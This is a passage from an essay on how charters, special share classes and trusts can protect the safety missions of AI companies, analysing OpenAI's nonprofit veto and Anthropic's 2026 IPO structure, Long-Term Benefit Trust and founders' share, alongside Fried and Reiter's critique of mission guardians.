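With an 80% threshold, anyone with more than 20% of the votes can block a change. The clothing maker's founders, with 41% after four funding rounds, would still have 21% after the seventh but only 17% after the eighth. A supermajority requirement therefore delays the point at which founders who keep selling shares lose their veto. It also lets a minority block sensible corrections, such as replacing an outdated safety test. Founders can reduce that problem by letting an ordinary majority approve any amendment that an independent reviewer certifies as strengthening the protection.

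The charter can create a single special share, give it to a nonprofit, and forbid certain changes without the nonprofit's consent. This veto does not weaken when the company sells more stock. The share needs no right to dividends, so investors lose nothing until the nonprofit uses the veto. But the protection depends on the nonprofit, which might lose interest, run out of money, or agree to a bad change in return for a donation. The charter should bar the nonprofit from selling the share or taking payment for its consent, and should specify who receives the share if the nonprofit closes.

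OpenAI uses a special class of this kind, Class N stock, which gives its nonprofit power over the PBC's board. The nonprofit's veto over Article III covers both the mission and the safety clause, so investors need its agreement to delete the safety clause, even if they keep the mission. These rights do not depend on the size of the nonprofit's stake, which new share issues could reduce. The main weakness is that the two boards overlap, so most of the people deciding whether to use the veto might already have approved the change as directors of the PBC.

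Notice to a regulator partly makes up for that. Under its 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice of certain major changes to its structure, so it could not give up its benefit corporation status as quietly as xAI did. Notice alone does not let the attorney general veto a change, but three weeks is long enough to ask questions and, if necessary, seek a court order.

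At most companies, requiring notice to the attorney general before an amendment would do little to protect the priority. A clothing maker's charter can promise 21 days' notice, but if no charity is involved, the attorney general will usually have no legal ground for stopping the change. Public notice, or notice to a nonprofit with a veto, would be more useful.

### Anthropic's prospectus and charter

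Anthropic protects its mission mainly through how its directors are chosen, and appears not to rank its public benefit above other interests. The prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 describes the ordinary Delaware duty to balance the public benefit with those interests.

The exhibits to the filing also made Anthropic's governance documents public, including five charter and bylaw documents and the agreements behind the trust and the founders' special share (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). No published account of these documents appears to describe a clause that puts the public benefit first, even only for decisions about safety.

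After the listing, Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other stockholders | At most 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with limits on one seat |
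| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

(Anthropic's Class N is almost the opposite of OpenAI's, which carries control.) Only Classes A and N have a financial claim on the company.

Anthropic sold its shares on these terms. It priced them at $83 on November 18, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

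Public investors therefore seem willing to buy stock in a company they cannot control. Anthropic told them that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But buyers may have expected large profits and judged that the trust would rarely interfere. The sale also doesn't show whether investors would accept a ranking, since Anthropic did not offer one.

Investors did gain a right to sue over the duty to balance. Section 367 requires them to hold shares worth $2 million, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price.

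### The trust and the seventh director

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to give its directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit and public benefit when a decision could have effects far beyond Anthropic. The reasoning is sound because directors tend to side with the people who elect them.

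The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October, four of the five seats were filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

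The trust does not fully control its majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board. By Ortutay's account, the trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders, in practice the co-founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders will probably control. Nasdaq allows this because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee.

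Suppose the trust believes the board is about to release a dangerous model. It can replace its three directors with more cautious people, but the founders' three directors may still favour the release. The seventh director would then decide, and the trust could not remove that director without the committee's consent. Gadinis also notes that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

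An empty seat could also help the founders. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the charter that applied before the listing. Under that charter, the chief executive broke most ties. If the new charter kept that rule and the seventh seat were vacant, the chief executive would break a three-to-three tie in the founders' favor.

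The trustees cannot intervene in the decision itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and change some of the directors. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. This gave the trustees a chance to act through their directors beforehand.

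### The founders' 50.1%

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, so their total share of the vote is higher. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but giving away ordinary shares does not reduce the Class F vote.

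Lichtenberg describes two limits on the share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so other investors would decide. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

In Delaware, 50.1% of the vote is normally enough to change the named benefit, give up PBC status or approve a merger. At Anthropic, the founders might still fail, because the board must first propose the change and the charter may require another vote, such as one by the Class E employees. With three directors of their own, the founders would need one more board vote. The seventh director could therefore decide whether the mission stays in the charter, as well as how the company handles a particular model.

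This structure protects the mission well against outside investors. They cannot abolish the mission because the founders can outvote them on any general matter, and a hostile buyer cannot gain control by buying Class A shares. The structure offers much less protection against the founders themselves, who might change their minds or come to see growth as the best route to safety.

The protection against investors also weakens when the Class F share expires. Class A holders will then control the general vote and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The Class T share does not expire, so the trust would then become more important. The commentator Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

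### Who can change the trust

From the start, the trust's designers let a supermajority of stockholders amend it. In 2023, Anthropic's outside lawyers described this on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time because they thought the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

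*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out how much this power might matter. It also noted that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Anthropic had not made that agreement public, so outsiders could not tell how many investors it would take to disable the trust. If a few large investors could have disabled it together, the trustees might have hesitated to oppose them.

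The LessWrong post found no provision in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. The post inferred that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has since filed.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the listing changed who holds this power. Investors had it in 2023, partly to protect their money. Now any override appears to need the founders' support, and employees have a say through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a rival. Employees may care about the mission more than the average investor, but many also own ordinary shares and could lose a lot of money if a model is delayed.

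Founders who copy the trust should publish the override rule from the first day. They should also require a waiting period of perhaps six months and a written explanation, so that stockholders cannot remove the trustees during a dispute over a release.

### Whether choosing the directors can replace a ranking

Guardians who choose directors can handle problems the drafters did not foresee. A priority clause for release decisions does not cover lobbying or a contract with the military, but cautious directors can raise safety concerns about both. Directors can also act without a lawsuit. In the hypothetical release decision, a board majority that put great weight on public safety would wait for the three months of tests and accept the $300 million loss.

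Without a priority clause, four other directors could lawfully release the model. The trust would have no legal complaint about the decision, and it could not recall the model by replacing its directors afterwards. With a priority clause, the trust could cite the clause before the vote, and a stockholder could go to court if the board ignored it.

The people who choose the directors may not put the mission first either. Anthropic says the trustees have the independence to "balance the interests of the public alongside" those of stockholders, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit owes its duty to the mission. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's membership gives that view some support, since none of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Before the listing, the trust's choices for the board included Reed Hastings, co-founder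 of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They may still be careful directors, but the duty to balance does not require them to prefer safety when it is expensive.

Anthropic's founders made some promises about such cases in a letter published with the prospectus. They wrote that they would keep the option of moving more slowly for the sake of safety, even at a competitive disadvantage, and that Claude would stay free of advertising. Vonk reports that they gave the example of a model they had held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. That example is better evidence than a promise alone. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. A founders' letter is also much easier to abandon than a charter, because nobody has to vote on the change.

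Choosing the directors therefore works better as a supplement to a ranking than as a substitute for it. A company could combine the two by writing a priority for safety decisions into its charter, letting a trust elect most of the board, and giving the trust enough stock to sue if the board ignores the priority. The choice of the seventh director would then matter less, because even one the founders preferred would have to follow the clause.

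### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians

In 2026, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and a co-author, Reiter, argued that guardians of a company's mission can harm both its investors and the mission. Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, and it could not easily replace that board's members.

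In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Fortune (2026) reports that several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. Fried told the magazine that the board members "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and called the arrangement ill-considered.

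The decision cost investors money, and it also failed to achieve its aim because it barely changed where people could buy the ice cream. In 2022, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The board sued Unilever, its parent company, and later settled.

The second example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board brought Altman back. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left. The board had full legal power over the company, but using it left fewer people there to defend safety.

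The Ben & Jerry's example applies only partly to an AI company. The Ben & Jerry's board controlled the mission of one small subsidiary, while Unilever's shareholders bore the cost across hundreds of other brands. Anthropic's trust helps choose the board of the whole company, and those directors must consider what a decision costs its stockholders. The trust is also easier to override than the Ben & Jerry's board was. This answers much of Fried's complaint, but it also means the trust protects the mission less well, because the founders and employees could overrule it in the kind of dispute it exists for.

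Disclosing the terms makes an arrangement fair to investors, but it doesn't make the arrangement wise. Anthropic's investors knew the terms when they bought. Unilever also knew the terms of its deal, and it still came to regret them.

OpenAI's crisis is stronger evidence, because it happened at an AI company and the board was acting on its view of the mission. It suggests that guardians need the staff's support, whatever the charter says. At the time, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", which gave employees little reason to side with them. A fuller explanation might have helped, but employees also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

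The board also used a drastic power, since dismissing a popular chief executive put everyone's job and shares at risk at once. OpenAI's safety committee has since delayed individual models, apparently without resistance from managers. Guardians may therefore do better with a narrow power they can use often, such as requiring another month of tests, than with a drastic one they can use only once. A priority clause makes the narrow power easier to use because guardians can explain a delay by citing a rule that staff and investors accepted when they joined.
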